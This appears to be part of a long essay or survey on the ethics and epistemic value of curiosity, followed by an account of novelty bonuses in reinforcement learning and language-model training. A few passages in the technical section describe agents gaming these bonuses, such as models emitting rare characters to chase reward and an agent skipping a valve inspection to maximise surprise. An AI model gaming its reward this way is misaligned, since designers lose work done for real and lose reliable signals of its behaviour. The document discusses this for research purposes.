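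Curiosity can also be wrong solely because of its social context. Manson's character Tony goes to the funeral of a man's young daughter and asks the grieving father, an expert on porcelain, what his figurine is worth. Porcelain is not a private subject, and asking an expert is normally a good way to learn about it. Later, in a restaurant, Tony loudly asks a friend how her trial for theft went. This is worse than bad timing, because it reveals the trial to everybody at the table. He also installs a hidden camera to check up on the friend's daughter while she babysits his son. Manson connects this to Augustine's condemnation of people who demanded signs from God instead of trusting him. One can reject Augustine's view of faith and still think that constant checking is incompatible with trusting a person.

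Risk alone doesn't make an inquiry wrong. Manson says only that a virtuous person won't put herself or others at risk needlessly, and he allows that a dangerous investigation may show courage. He places Unit 731 at the other extreme. Scientists in this Japanese military unit infected Chinese civilians with plague and anthrax during the Second World War and cut some of them open alive. Between these cases, a person needs practical wisdom to judge whether an answer is worth the danger, and Manson gives no formula for making that judgment.

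### Celebrity magazines and the neighbour's diary

Inquiry also takes time that the person could have spent on something else. Besides Mary, the scientist who reads celebrity magazines instead of studying colour vision, Manson describes a man who wants to raise money for a children's hospital in Malawi but never does, because he spends his evenings on social media finding out what his friends are up to. His case shows that idle curiosity can displace a good that has nothing to do with knowledge.

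Manson offers two diagnoses that rely on the person's own values. Such people may budget their time badly and not notice what their reading keeps them from doing, or they may be weak-willed and keep reading although they know they should stop. Neither diagnosis would fit a Mary who had the same gift but no interest in science and was content with her magazines. To find fault with her, one would have to say, as Aquinas would, that she prefers a lesser kind of knowledge to a greater. Manson accepts that knowledge of celebrities is worth less than some scientific knowledge, but denies that it is worthless. He doesn't say whether a contented Mary would have a duty to use her talent for the benefit of others.

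Up to this point, Manson has explained the faults of curiosity without condemning any subject as such. He makes an exception for private facts about people, such as their health, beliefs and relationships. He relies on the philosophers Charles Fried, who argued that privacy is essential to intimacy, trust and friendship, and James Rachels, who pointed out that breaches of privacy can embarrass and harm people.

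The story of Tom and his neighbour Jerry tests this exception by varying how Tom learns that Jerry has cancer. When Tom breaks in and reads the diary, he does several wrong things, including burglary. Manson removes the burglary in one version, where Tom notices Jerry talking anxiously on the phone by an open window and goes out into his own yard to listen. Tom does not trespass, but he still does wrong. In another version, Tom is visiting a relative in hospital when he sees Jerry, a heavy smoker, leave the cancer ward in distress, and he draws the obvious conclusion. He does nothing wrong, although he learns the same fact as the eavesdropper.

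The eavesdropper is at fault because he sets out to learn something that Jerry has a legitimate interest in keeping to himself, without a purpose that would justify it. The knowledge itself can't be the problem, since Tom is innocent at the hospital. The method alone can't be either, because listening through the window to find out which radio station Jerry likes would be harmless. A murder investigation might justify the eavesdropping, as Manson allows for the police officer who reads the diary. Aquinas would probably have agreed, since he approved of inquiring into other people's conduct when one's position requires it.

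### A vice that produces knowledge

Kotsonis (2022), in *A novel understanding of the nature of epistemic vice*, points out that the two leading theories of intellectual vice can't explain why prying counts as one when the person who pries ends up knowing more. One is the philosopher Quassim Cassam's view that intellectual vices are traits, attitudes and ways of thinking, such as closed-mindedness, that get in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. The other traces these vices to bad motives, such as a lack of interest in the truth.

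Kotsonis describes a man, John, who intercepts his neighbours' letters, reads them, and then passes them on. John badly wants to know things, learns a great deal, and doesn't use what he learns against anybody. He isn't blocking knowledge or indifferent to it, so he has no intellectual vice under either theory. Kotsonis would therefore extend Cassam's definition to traits that systematically cause other kinds of "epistemic harm". The harm here is that John's neighbours lose the power to decide who knows their medical results or bank balances as soon as he reads their letters, even if he never tells anyone.

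Kotsonis gives two reasons not to treat John's fault as simply moral. The first is that philosophers who treat intellectual virtues as character traits, including Zagzebski and Baehr, are reluctant to draw a sharp line between moral and intellectual vices. The second, that the harm John causes involves knowledge throughout, is less convincing. Kotsonis borrows the idea of being wronged as a knower from Miranda Fricker, whose central case is a speaker whom listeners disbelieve out of prejudice. John's neighbours know as much as before, and nobody doubts their word. They have lost their privacy, and calling this an epistemic harm adds little.

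The example is still a problem for anyone who thinks that curiosity is never the vice. Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies attribute the worst cases to malevolence, with curiosity as a means, but John bears no malice. They would have to say that he lacks respect for his neighbours, or the judgement to see when to leave a question alone. That is plausible, but a person with less curiosity and no more respect would have left the letters alone, so the fault seems to require both curiosity and a lack of respect.

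Kotsonis also considers a scientist who secretly reads her colleagues' results and makes a major discovery. He grants that the benefits might outweigh the harm but still says she displays a vice, because whether a trait is a vice depends on what it usually does. Carelessness, for example, is a vice even though a careless researcher may get lucky once.

### In defence of idle curiosity and gossip

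A person can accept all this and still enjoy a celebrity magazine because, as Manson says, a well-balanced life has room for idleness. Plutarch would answer that small indulgences grow into large ones. Perhaps they do for some people, but readers of celebrity magazines don't generally go on to steal their neighbours' letters, and Plutarch gives no reason to expect them to.

Alfano and Robinson defend gossip more ambitiously in *Gossip as a burdened virtue*. They argue that talking about people behind their backs helps others decide whom to trust, and punishes bad behaviour at less risk than direct confrontation. In 1990, women at Brown University wrote the names of as many as thirty male students on a library bathroom wall, accusing them of rape. Cleaners scrubbed the list off several times, and women rewrote it. Alfano and Robinson think that people can gossip too little as well as too much.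 One of their examples of too little gossip comes from the television comedy *Peep Show*, in which a man sends his friend to fill in at his job without mentioning that the employer expects sexual favours.

Alfano and Robinson conclude that gossiping well can be a "burdened virtue", Lisa Tessman's term for a trait that contributes to a good life only because it helps people survive or resist oppression. It would be better if universities dealt properly with rape and nobody needed a list on a wall. Both accept that gossip is often wrong and that people judge strangers' characters on very little evidence. The subject usually can't reply, as one of the men on the Brown list complained. They therefore think that people who could safely complain openly should usually do so, and that gossip by the powerful about the weak can itself be a means of oppression.

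Their argument defends passing on a warning, and by extension seeking one. A woman who asks former employees whether a manager harasses his staff, before she accepts a job with him, is trying to learn something she needs to know. Kotsonis's example is a different kind of gossip, in which Nick presses his boss's former lover for details of the boss's affairs, wealth and panic attacks. Nick doesn't need any of this, so one can approve of the woman's questions and condemn his.

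The ordinary gossip of offices and dinner parties falls between these two. It is true, breaks no confidence and warns nobody of anything. Fabre (2023), in *The Morality of Gossip*, accepts that it is fun and brings people closer together, but argues it can still wrong the people it is about. She imagines two academics, Anna and Bob, discussing their colleague Caroline, who faces a difficult career decision and has a marriage under strain. If they talk about it with concern, Fabre wouldn't call it gossip. If they discuss it lightheartedly to pass the time, they trivialize something that is serious to Caroline and use her for their amusement in a way they know she would object to.

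Someone might say that Anna and Bob are using information about Caroline, not Caroline herself. Fabre concedes that this distinction holds in some cases. If you warn your teenage daughter about drink-driving by mentioning an accident that a friend had forty years ago, you are only using a fact. If the accident happened last month, and you talk at length about your friend's feelings and the effects on her family, you are using your friend. The line is not precise, but most people would recognise the difference if they were the friend.

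The philosopher Sissela Bok holds that gossip doesn't intrude on anyone if it never gets back to its subject. Fabre disagrees. Suppose Bob tries to share something intimate about Caroline and Anna refuses to listen. Fabre thinks Bob has wronged Caroline, even though nothing in her life has changed. Manson reached the same verdict on Tom, who tried and failed to read Jerry's emails. People who judge actions only by their effects will reject both verdicts, but they could still object to the trait behind such attempts, since someone who keeps trying to pry will eventually succeed.

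Fabre makes an exception for people who have forfeited their claim to be left alone. Another colleague, Drew, has affairs with his graduate students. The university does nothing, and he could ruin the career of anyone who complained openly. Anna may warn new members of the department behind his back. But she wrongs him if she also tells them about his expensive lifestyle, because his spending has nothing to do with his conduct with students.

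## What makes one question more worth answering than another?

Manson and Ross both rank some knowledge above other knowledge, but neither can say how to measure the difference. Philosophers of knowledge faced the same problem when they asked what inquiry is for. If people only wanted to collect as many truths as possible, William Alston observed, they could do no better than to memorise telephone directories.

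According to the trivial-truths argument, if people inquire in order to get truth, they should want every truth equally. They don't, so they must be after something else, or something more. *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor, 2012) collects several versions of this argument. Michael DePaul's version compares everything you believe about a well-established scientific theory, including the evidence for it, with a set of true beliefs about simple sums and whatever is passing through your mind. The first set seems better, although the two contain the same number of truths. *The Measure of Knowledge* (Treanor, 2013) quotes Ernest Sosa, who says that a cubic foot of the Sahara holds a trove of facts about how far one grain of sand lies from another, and that few facts could interest us less.

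One objection is that every truth is worth something, and that we ignore the sand only because we are busy. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, attributes this view to Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch. He tests it by imagining that you will live forever and that there are 53 specks of dust on your desk. You have time to count them, but it still doesn't seem worth doing.

Kvanvig and Lynch could reply that the value is there but too small to notice. Whitcomb (2018) gives them some support in *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, since he thinks it is better to have a true belief than a false one about the number of grains of sand on earth, even if you have never wondered about it. But a true belief can be better than a false one without being worth the effort of getting it. Even if every truth has some value, we still have to explain why some have much more than others.

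### Being interested and being interesting

Alston and Alvin Goldman both answer that we want truth about "topics of interest or importance to us". Grimm (2011), in *What Is Interesting?*, objects that anything can become a topic of interest to somebody. Goldman's own example of a trivial question is which number is listed 323rd in the telephone directory for Wichita, Kansas. But that question would interest someone who wants to call that subscriber, or someone whose job is to check the directory for mistakes.

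This objection has little force if the aim is to advise people on what to look up, because a patient does need to know where the dentist's office is. But Alston and Goldman wanted to describe what we care about from a purely intellectual point of view, and nobody wants the dentist's address for intellectual reasons. Grimm concludes that being interested in a topic is different from the topic being interesting. A person can also find a topic interesting without pursuing it. Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* was a best-seller for years, but many of its buyers seem to have given up after a few pages. Grimm thinks they gave up because they found cosmology too hard, not because they found it dull.

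### Does curiosity make a question significant?

Whitcomb considers whether a truth is significant because it satisfies someone's curiosity. On the simplest version, a truth is significant for you if it answers a question you are curious about now. But people usually stop being curious once they know the answer, so hardly anything you know would be significant. If past curiosity counts too, we need a way to weigh what you wondered about a minute ago against what you wondered about as a child. Asking what you would be curious about if you knew all the facts doesn't help, because you would have nothing left to wonder about.

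Goldman counts a question as worth answering even if you would become curious about it only after learning some further fact. Whitcomb replies that some religious people would never become curious about whether God exists, whatever they learned, yet having the truth about it would still be valuable for them.

Whitcomb prefers a proposal by the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher that a truth is significant for you if it answers a question you are curious about or is relevant to such an answer. Someone who wonders how a seed becomes a plant has a reason to care that genes control development, and therefore that strands of DNA encode genes. This definition still refers to present curiosity, so it may not solve Whitcomb's first problem. It does better with broad questions, because someone who has learned part of how a seed becomes a plant can still wonder about the rest. Whitcomb admits that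 the notion of relevance needs more work.

Grimm had already objected to explaining significance by curiosity. If you hear a familiar song and can't remember who sang it, you may drop everything to find out, but the question isn't interesting. You have only noticed a gap in what you know. Some psychologists distinguish this kind of curiosity, which feels like being deprived of something, from the kind that feels like interest. Whitcomb could say that only the second kind makes a question significant. But if interest is a response to what is interesting, he would have to explain what makes things interesting without appealing to curiosity.

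In *Curiosity and Pleasure*, Brady (2018) argues that curiosity doesn't follow importance at all. He draws on the psychologist Paul Silvia, who thinks people become interested in something when it seems new or complex and they expect to be able to understand it. In some experiments Silvia describes, people ranked randomly generated polygons and found the complex ones most interesting and the simplest most enjoyable. Art experts take more interest in complex abstract images than novices do, presumably because they expect to understand them. Making a boring task more important can persuade people to stick at it without making it more interesting.

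These findings show that people's interest in something doesn't always match its importance. They don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, and the polygons matter little to anyone. Brady's everyday examples are more persuasive. He wants to know whether the Paris underground is more extensive than London's, but he doesn't think people who don't care are making a mistake.

He still thinks curiosity is valuable, and compares it to pleasure. On the theory he favours, a warm bath is pleasant because we like the sensation, which need not have any special merit that makes us like it. Similarly, being curious may be good even if there is nothing especially good about the truths we are curious about. He also expects the habit to benefit people over time, because they are better off with a wide range of knowledge. A taste for what is new widens that range, and a preference for what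 they can understand keeps them from wasting effort. This argument is close to Schmitt and Lahroodi's case for undirected curiosity, and is a reasonable defence of rewarding novelty in general. But it gives no reason to choose between two equally new and equally understandable questions.

### Grimm's basic questions

In the 2008 paper, Grimm tried to identify interesting questions by their form. He thought the purest intellectual curiosity asks why things are one way rather than another, as when people notice that the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. But one can ask this about anything, including why a grain of sand lies three millimetres from its neighbour rather than four. Grimm himself quotes Alston's remark that we can seek an explanation of any fact.

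His 2011 paper proposes three basic questions, which he thinks would be interesting even if the answers had no obvious use. They are "What is there?", "How does it work?" and "How did it get to be that way?"

Grimm argues that people who ask "What is there?" want to know what kinds of things exist, such as the types of elementary particle or the species of animal, rather than a complete inventory. Philosophers call dividing the world into these kinds "carving nature at its joints." The number of grains in a patch of the Sahara would belong in a complete inventory, but the patch's boundary is arbitrary. We learn nothing about the kinds of things there are by counting its grains or by looking up the 323rd number in the directory.

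Grimm finds support for this in what fascinates people. Fireflies give off light, which most people don't expect an animal to do, and polar bears survive where it seems no large warm-blooded animal could. He suggests that such cases hold our attention because we suspect we have divided up the world in the wrong places. He thinks this also explains why we find novelty interesting in general. If he is right, novelty matters as a sign that our picture of the world may be mistaken. An exact count of the grains would be new to everyone but wouldn't suggest such a mistake.

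"How does it work?" covers scientific laws, because we can use a law such as force equals mass times acceleration to work out how a change in one quantity would affect the others. The question also explains how a dull fact can become interesting. The number of redheads in Beiseker, a town in Alberta, is normally a dull fact, but if there were as many redheads there as blondes and brunettes combined, people would want to know why.

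The third question, which Grimm illustrates with the life of Rutherford B. Hayes, a nineteenth-century American president, causes more trouble. The patch of desert also has a history, and one could ask how it came to have exactly that many grains. Grimm raises the same worry about a saucer of mud and leaves it open. He can't repeat that the patch isn't a kind of thing, because Hayes isn't a kind of thing either. A better answer may be that Hayes's life helps explain other events, whereas the history of the patch explains almost nothing else. A question's interest would then depend on how much its answer explains rather than on its form.

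Grimm then adds a fourth question, "How should I live?", and suggests that our interest in the other three derives from it. We want to live well, which requires knowing how the world will respond to what we do. He therefore defends celebrity gossip, which Baehr has called "epistemic rubbish". Rich and famous people have what many others want, so their divorces and breakdowns are evidence about whether money and fame make people happy. Grimm defends only an interest in celebrities, not an obsession, and he admits that an actor's eighth stay in a rehabilitation clinic is merely tiresome, perhaps because we have learned the lesson by then. On this view, Mary's first few magazines might have taught her something about life, and the next hundred very little. Jerry's diary would presumably be interesting too, even though its contents are none of the reader's business.

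The proposal has other difficulties, some of which Grimm points out himself. The question of where your next meal is coming from matters a great deal to your well-being but isn't interesting, and he has no good explanation for this. His son might also be fascinated by eclipses without any thought of controlling his surroundings. Grimm replies that an interest that began with practical needs may have spread beyond them, or that understanding the world may be part of living well. He accepts that the second reply depends on a controversial view of the good life.

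Grimm also has to account for disagreement about what is interesting. Silvia and another psychologist, Todd Kashdan, say there is no evidence that some things interest nearly everyone. Grimm answers that pictures, animals and events are interesting relative to what a person expects, but that questions can be interesting in themselves. If almost every creature glowed, we would marvel at a housefly instead of a firefly. So he thinks a person can be bored by fireflies without making a mistake, but is missing something if they don't care what kind of universe we live in. Grimm isn't sure how to classify the Big Bang, because it is an event, yet a person who found it boring would seem to be at fault.

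### Significance that depends on purposes

Kitcher once thought that some truths were significant whatever anyone cared about. According to Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, Kitcher gave this up in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), where he argues that significance depends on what a community needs and wants to know. Longino (2022), in *Science and the Common Good*, describes the change as giving up any single standard of scientific significance.

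Magnus explains why it is hard to define significance without appealing to people's interests. If a truth were significant whenever it helped us discover more truths, a better method of cataloguing trivia would be significant. We could require that the further truths also matter, but then we would still have to explain what makes them matter.

Kitcher represents the relations between questions in a significance graph, a diagram in which arrows run from one question to others that matter because of it. Magnus illustrates this with early research on syphilis. People wanted to know what caused the disease so that they could stay healthy, so researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season. After they discovered the bacillus responsible, the question about the seasons lost its significance because no important question depended on its answer any longer, even though the answer was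 still true.

The questions at the top of the graph don't get their significance from any others. Some reflect practical aims. The rest come from what Kitcher calls natural curiosity, such as wondering how living things grow or what dinosaurs were like. He adds that we expect other people to see the point of these questions, which would exclude the singer of the song. But he also says natural curiosity depends partly on culture. A society fascinated by the family trees of film stars could put questions about them at the top of its graph, and Kitcher would have to call those questions significant for that society.

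Kitcher does have a way to criticise how a society spends its research money. He imagines an ideal discussion in which people learn about one another's preferences, hear from experts which projects are possible, consider the costs and the ethical problems, and then vote. Science is "well-ordered" if it pursues the projects these people would have chosen, whether or not anyone holds the discussion. The vote is also meant to settle how much each project matters, which the significance graph doesn't show. Magnus argues that even this ideal would not give a precise programme for basic research. The result depends on natural curiosity, which Kitcher leaves largely unanalysed.

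### Treanor's reply: more truth, not better truth

Everyone discussed so far has accepted that inquirers want something besides truth. Treanor thinks the argument for this is bad. In the 2012 paper, he imagines an inquirer choosing between two doors. One hides the distance between two grains of sand, and the other hides the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. She will choose the second, supposedly because she wants significance as well as truth.

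Suppose the first door hides the fact that a man called Affan has a daughter, and the second that he has a daughter and a son. She will choose the second again, and a desire for truth alone explains why, since the second door hides more of it. Her choice between sand and stars can prove that she wants something besides truth only if both of those doors hide the same amount of truth, and nobody has shown that they do.

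Treanor doubts that we can make the comparison fair by breaking each sentence into its simplest parts, because the process may have no clear end. Grammar doesn't reveal how much a sentence contains. The sentence about stars has no "and" in it, but it includes the claims that stars form, that they form from clouds, and that the clouds consist of molecular hydrogen. Bertrand Russell pointed out that "Socrates is dead" combines two claims, that Socrates was alive and that he isn't now. "Affan has a daughter" also combines two, that he has a child and that the child is female. Treanor compares counting sentences to measure truth to counting swigs to measure whisky, but says that sentences vary much more in size than swigs do.

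This shows a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that the fact about stars contains more truth. The argument for that is in Treanor's 2013 paper, which compares two gifted people. Smith travels the world and learns everything in the thirty volumes of the *Encyclopedia Britannica*. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, pulling out a tape measure and remembering the reading, millions of times. Treanor stipulates that for every elementary truth Smith learns, Jones learns at least one about his tape. Smith still seems to know far more, so the amount a person knows can't be the number of truths they know. Treanor adds that if there are infinitely many truths, you are ignorant of just as many now as when you were ten, though you are clearly less ignorant.

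He then looks for a better measure and considers one based on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On this measure, you know more when the worlds your knowledge leaves open are all closer to the real one. Learning that there are electrons rules out worlds very unlike ours, whereas learning that a shirt has an even number of threads rules out only worlds that differ slightly. But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so by this measure learning mathematics could not add to anyone's knowledge.

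Treanor therefore proposes measuring knowledge by similarity, so that one person knows more than another if the first person's knowledge gives a picture of the world that is more like the real one. A representation, like a portrait, can be incomplete and still be a good likeness, so this measure avoids the trouble with mathematics. It also explains why we neglect trivial truths even though we want truth, just as gold miners prefer nuggets to dust even though they want gold.

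This measure relies on a notion of similarity that Treanor acknowledges he doesn't explain, though he argues that we need it anyway. It also requires that two things can be more or less similar overall, regardless of anyone's interests, which philosophers have disputed. If they are right, our purposes determine which resemblances count, and Kitcher's account of significance applies to Treanor's measure as well.

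The story of Smith and Jones is also less decisive than it looks, because encyclopedia editors choose what to include partly by what they consider important. When we say that Smith knows more, we may mean that he knows more of what matters. And the measure covers only significance for understanding, so it gives almost no weight to facts that matter only for what someone does next, such as whether the last bus has gone.

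Sass, in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*, tries to make Treanor's idea more definite. He imagines a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the world a set of statements represents. A statement's significance is how much adding it to the set raises the score. The fact that hydrogen has an atomic number of 1 would raise it much more than the fact that his office chair is mesh. Sass suggests that a statement tends to add more if it is general or informative, or if it concerns something large or fundamental. But he gives no formula for weighing these features, and they can conflict. For example, he thinks it is more significant that two skyscrapers stand fifty metres apart than that two oxygen atoms are a centimetre apart, although atoms are more fundamental.

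### What a designer could use

Alston and Goldman's answer is the easiest to turn into a reward. The designer would give a bonus for information about topics the user cares about, assuming the system can learn what those are. Grimm's complaint matters less here, because an assistant that finds the dentist's address has done something useful. Inferring what users care about from their clicks is riskier, because it could lead to a larger bonus for naming the singer of a half-remembered song than for explaining cosmology.

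An agent using Grimm's list would earn a bonus only for observations that bear on what kinds of things there are, how they work or how they came about. It would earn nothing for counting the grains of sand in a patch of desert, as long as the system could recognise that the patch isn't a kind of thing. The list would have to leave out "How should I live?" or add a separate protection for privacy, since almost any neighbour's troubles bear on that question.

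A designer could use Kitcher's graph to reward explanatory reach. People would choose the questions at the top, and an observation would get a larger reward if it helped answer more of the questions beneath them. The designer would have to keep updating the graph, because a question can suddenly lose its significance, as the one about syphilis and the seasons did. The graph would also contain only connections that were already known. An engineer who didn't know that the joystick in Oudeyer's example moved the crane would not have drawn an arrow between them.

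On Treanor's view, a bonus shouldn't count new facts, because it would then reward Jones as much as Smith. Measuring information in bits doesn't solve this. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, learning the right one yields one bit, whether the question is about the threads in a shirt or the existence of a particle. A designer who followed Treanor would reward the agent for improving its overall picture of the world. But nobody can check that picture against the whole world, so the designer would have to test the agent on a selection of questions, and whoever chose them would be deciding which truths matter.

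## What do novelty bonuses pay an agent for?

The novelty bonuses researchers use include none of these accounts of significance. They measure how often the agent has observed something, how badly the agent predicted it, or how much the agent learned from it. Many descend from four methods published between 2016 and 2018. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, traces several bonuses used in language-model training to three of these methods. The fourth, information gain, now has language-model versions too.

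To compare the methods, imagine a program that looks after an office building and can do one of four things at each tick of its clock. It can watch a lobby display that shows one of 16 equally likely codes, chosen afresh every tick. It can read one of the 1,000 entries in the staff directory, which never change and are each one of the same 16 codes. It can read an entry in a colleague's diary, which also has 1,000 entries in these codes. Or it can test a basement valve that has a 10% chance of leaking. The program starts with the correct odds for all of these but has not yet seen any results.

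### Counting visits

The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent meets the same thing:

bonus = β / √N

The bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has met a state, including this time, and β is the bonus's weight. The square root comes from statistics, where the margin of error around an average is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples. With β set to 1, the bonus is 1 the first time, 0.71 the second time and 0.1 the hundredth time.

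In the building, the program therefore earns 1,000 for reading the directory, 1,000 for reading the diary and 1 for testing the valve. It also earns 1 the first time it sees each code on the display, and less each time after that. By tick 10,000 each code has appeared about 625 times and another sighting earns only 0.04, but the program has earned about 780 in total from watching the display.

Exact counts are of little use when the agent sees camera images or video-game screens, because hardly any image appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with a "pseudo-count". They used a density model, a program that estimates how probable each possible screen is, given the screens so far. Let p be the model's probability for a screen just before the agent sees it, and p′ its probability for the same screen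 after learning from that sighting. One more sighting of a familiar screen hardly changes the probability. The pseudo-count is the number of earlier sightings that would explain the size of the change:

pseudo-count = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Suppose the model for the lobby display starts as if it had already seen each code once. When a code appears on the first tick, the model's probability for it rises from 1/16 to 2/17, and the formula gives 1. If a code appears three times in the first 16 ticks and again on the 17th, its probability rises from 4/32 to 5/33 at that fourth appearance. The formula then gives 4, so the bonus is 0.5.

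A density model has the advantage that it can generalize. A screen that shows a familiar room with an enemy in a new position already has a fairly high probability, so it earns a smaller bonus than a new room. Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are so rare that most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

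Language models hardly ever write a solution in the same words twice, so counting is difficult there too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, used a method based on coin flips. Each time the model produces a piece of text, the program pairs it with 20 fresh random values, each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict them. Since the flips are unpredictable, the network does best by outputting the average of the values it has seen with that text. The average of n flips tends toward zero as n grows, and its square is 1/n on average, so a small output means that the text is familiar. Adding the resulting novelty bonus to two standard training methods raised average accuracy on mathematics problems from 40.5% to 42.2% with one and from 42.2% to 44.9% with the other.

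They also had to add a filter that removes the bonus from content unrelated to solving the problem, such as meaningless repetition, needless blocks of code, and rare characters that the model produces "solely to chase the bonus". Someone has to decide what is unrelated to the problem, since this can't be determined from the count.

The designer also has to decide what counts as the same thing. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that searches through lines of reasoning and gives a larger bonus to those it has tried less. The standard version counts every wording separately, so a strategy that the model has tried eight times looks new when reworded. If each inferior strategy has m wordings, counting them separately wastes about m times as much effort in the long run as counting them together. Letting similar lines of reasoning share a count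 raised one model's average accuracy on mathematics by 3.79 percentage points without changing the model.

The same choice changes the totals in the building. If the program treats all entries with the same code as one thing, the directory yields about 230 instead of 1,000. If the lobby display also shows the time, and the program treats each combination of time and code as new, the display yields 1 per tick forever.

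### Prediction error and surprise

Another kind of bonus rewards the agent for observations that it predicted badly. The simplest way to measure this is surprise, in bits:

surprise = −log₂ q

where q is the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. A fair coin toss gives 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another. Every code on the display has a probability of 1/16, which makes 4 bits. A leaking valve gives 3.32 bits and a sound one gives 0.15, so the test gives 0.47 bits on average.

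A directory entry also gives 4 bits, but only once, because the program can remember it. The display gives 4 bits per tick forever, because remembering old codes doesn't help predict the next one. A program that maximizes its total surprise might read the directory and the diary, since they give as many bits per tick as the display until they run out. It would then watch the display forever and never test the valve, because a tick spent on the valve gives 0.47 bits on average, compared with 4 from the display.

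In the alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues studied, surprise is also one of the rewards that an agent maximises by skipping the inspection, however heavily it discounts later rewards. The same is true of a count bonus once the agent has at least 64 observations to collect.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, measured the error as a distance instead. Their agent has a network that predicts what will follow from its action, and

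bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η is a weight and the double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. They did not compare raw images, because an agent that did so could keep earning a bonus for watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, and the leaves make no difference to the agent.

To keep leaves out of the features, they trained another network to predict which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. The features are whatever this network learns to use for that prediction. A leaf's position doesn't help predict the action, so training doesn't push the network to represent it. With this bonus and no reward from the game, an agent got through a large part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*.

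Of the original four methods, this one comes closest to accounting for whether an observation matters. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover only things the agent controls and things that can affect it. The guessing task, though, directly encourages only features that reveal the agent's own actions. In the building, the code on the display reveals nothing about what the program just did, so the features would leave it out, as the designer wants. But a directory entry's number shows which entry the program opened, while the code written there doesn't, and the sight of the test equipment shows that the program tested the valve, whether or not the valve leaks. The program could therefore end up with almost no bonus for the contents of the directory or the result of the test.

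Some recent work still bases the bonus on prediction error. *What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) trained a model to look at images and describe in words what it expects to see after its next move. The bonus grows with the mismatch between this prediction and the next image. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the success rate rose from 61% to 74% when the task reward was sparse.

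They also found that the bonus could vanish too early, because a small network that translates between text and images learned quickly. They reset that network whenever its error stopped changing, after which familiar scenes earned a bonus again even though the scenes had not changed.

### Predicting a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons a prediction can go wrong. The agent may have seen few similar examples, the outcome may depend on chance, the model may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may have gone badly. Only the first is a sign of novelty, so the paper gives the agent a prediction problem that involves no chance or missing information.

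Their method uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers with no meaning. Training adjusts the other network, the predictor, to produce the same numbers for the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the remaining error:

bonus = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

where x is the observation. The error is small for observations that resemble earlier ones and usually large for those that don't. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits, using training sets made up of zeros and varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent with the bonus and no reward for points still found more than half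 of them.

The display in the building has only 16 pictures, so its bonus soon fades. The directory and the diary would earn a lot at first and less later, because the later entries look much like the earlier ones. We can't say how much without running the networks. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) calls this bonus hard to interpret, because it is a distance with no fixed scale between a network's internal numbers. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution instead, which lets us calculate how the bonus will shrink. In either version, the bonus for the valve test depends on what the gauge looks like. If the reading for a leak differs from the normal one by a single digit, a leak might earn very little.

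*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes random network distillation as widely used and notes that it requires no knowledge of the task. That is a large part of its appeal, since the same code can run on any game, but it also means that the method has no information about what matters in the task.

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models that solve mathematics problems. It applied the method to each complete answer and gave the bonus only to wrong ones, to encourage the model to try something different on problems it was failing. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 71.3% on a puzzle that involves making a target number from a few given ones, and from 80.8% to 82.5% on school mathematics. Punjwani and Goldblum instead gave their bonus only for correct solutions. In both cases a check on the final answer decides which attempts qualify. But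 two wrong answers that are equally unfamiliar to the predictor get the same bonus, even if one is a single step from the solution and the other is nonsense.

### Information gain

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, rewarded the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs about how its world works. Before the observation, the agent has a probability for each possibility, and afterwards it has updated probabilities. The bonus is

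bonus = η × D(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is calculated in bits by multiplying each new probability by log₂(new probability / old probability) and adding up the results.

If the valve leaks, the program's probability for a leak rises from 0.1 to 1, a gain of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the valve is sound, its probability for that rises from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.15 bits. The expected gain is 0.47 bits, the same as for surprise, because the result removes all the uncertainty. Reading a directory entry raises the probability of one code from 1/16 to 1, a gain of 4 bits. The whole directory gives 4,000 bits, as does the diary, and rereading either gives none.

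The program gains no information from the display, because it already had the right odds and each new code leaves them unchanged. A program that began by suspecting a pattern would gain some information while it ruled patterns out, and then the gain would shrink towards zero.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large neural network. Houthooft and colleagues approximated it by giving every weight a mean and a spread instead of a single value. After each step, their program works out how far the new observation would shift these means and spreads, divides the result by a typical recent value, and adds it to the task reward. They tested the method on simulated control tasks where the agent earned a reward only when it reached a goal, such as driving a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal.

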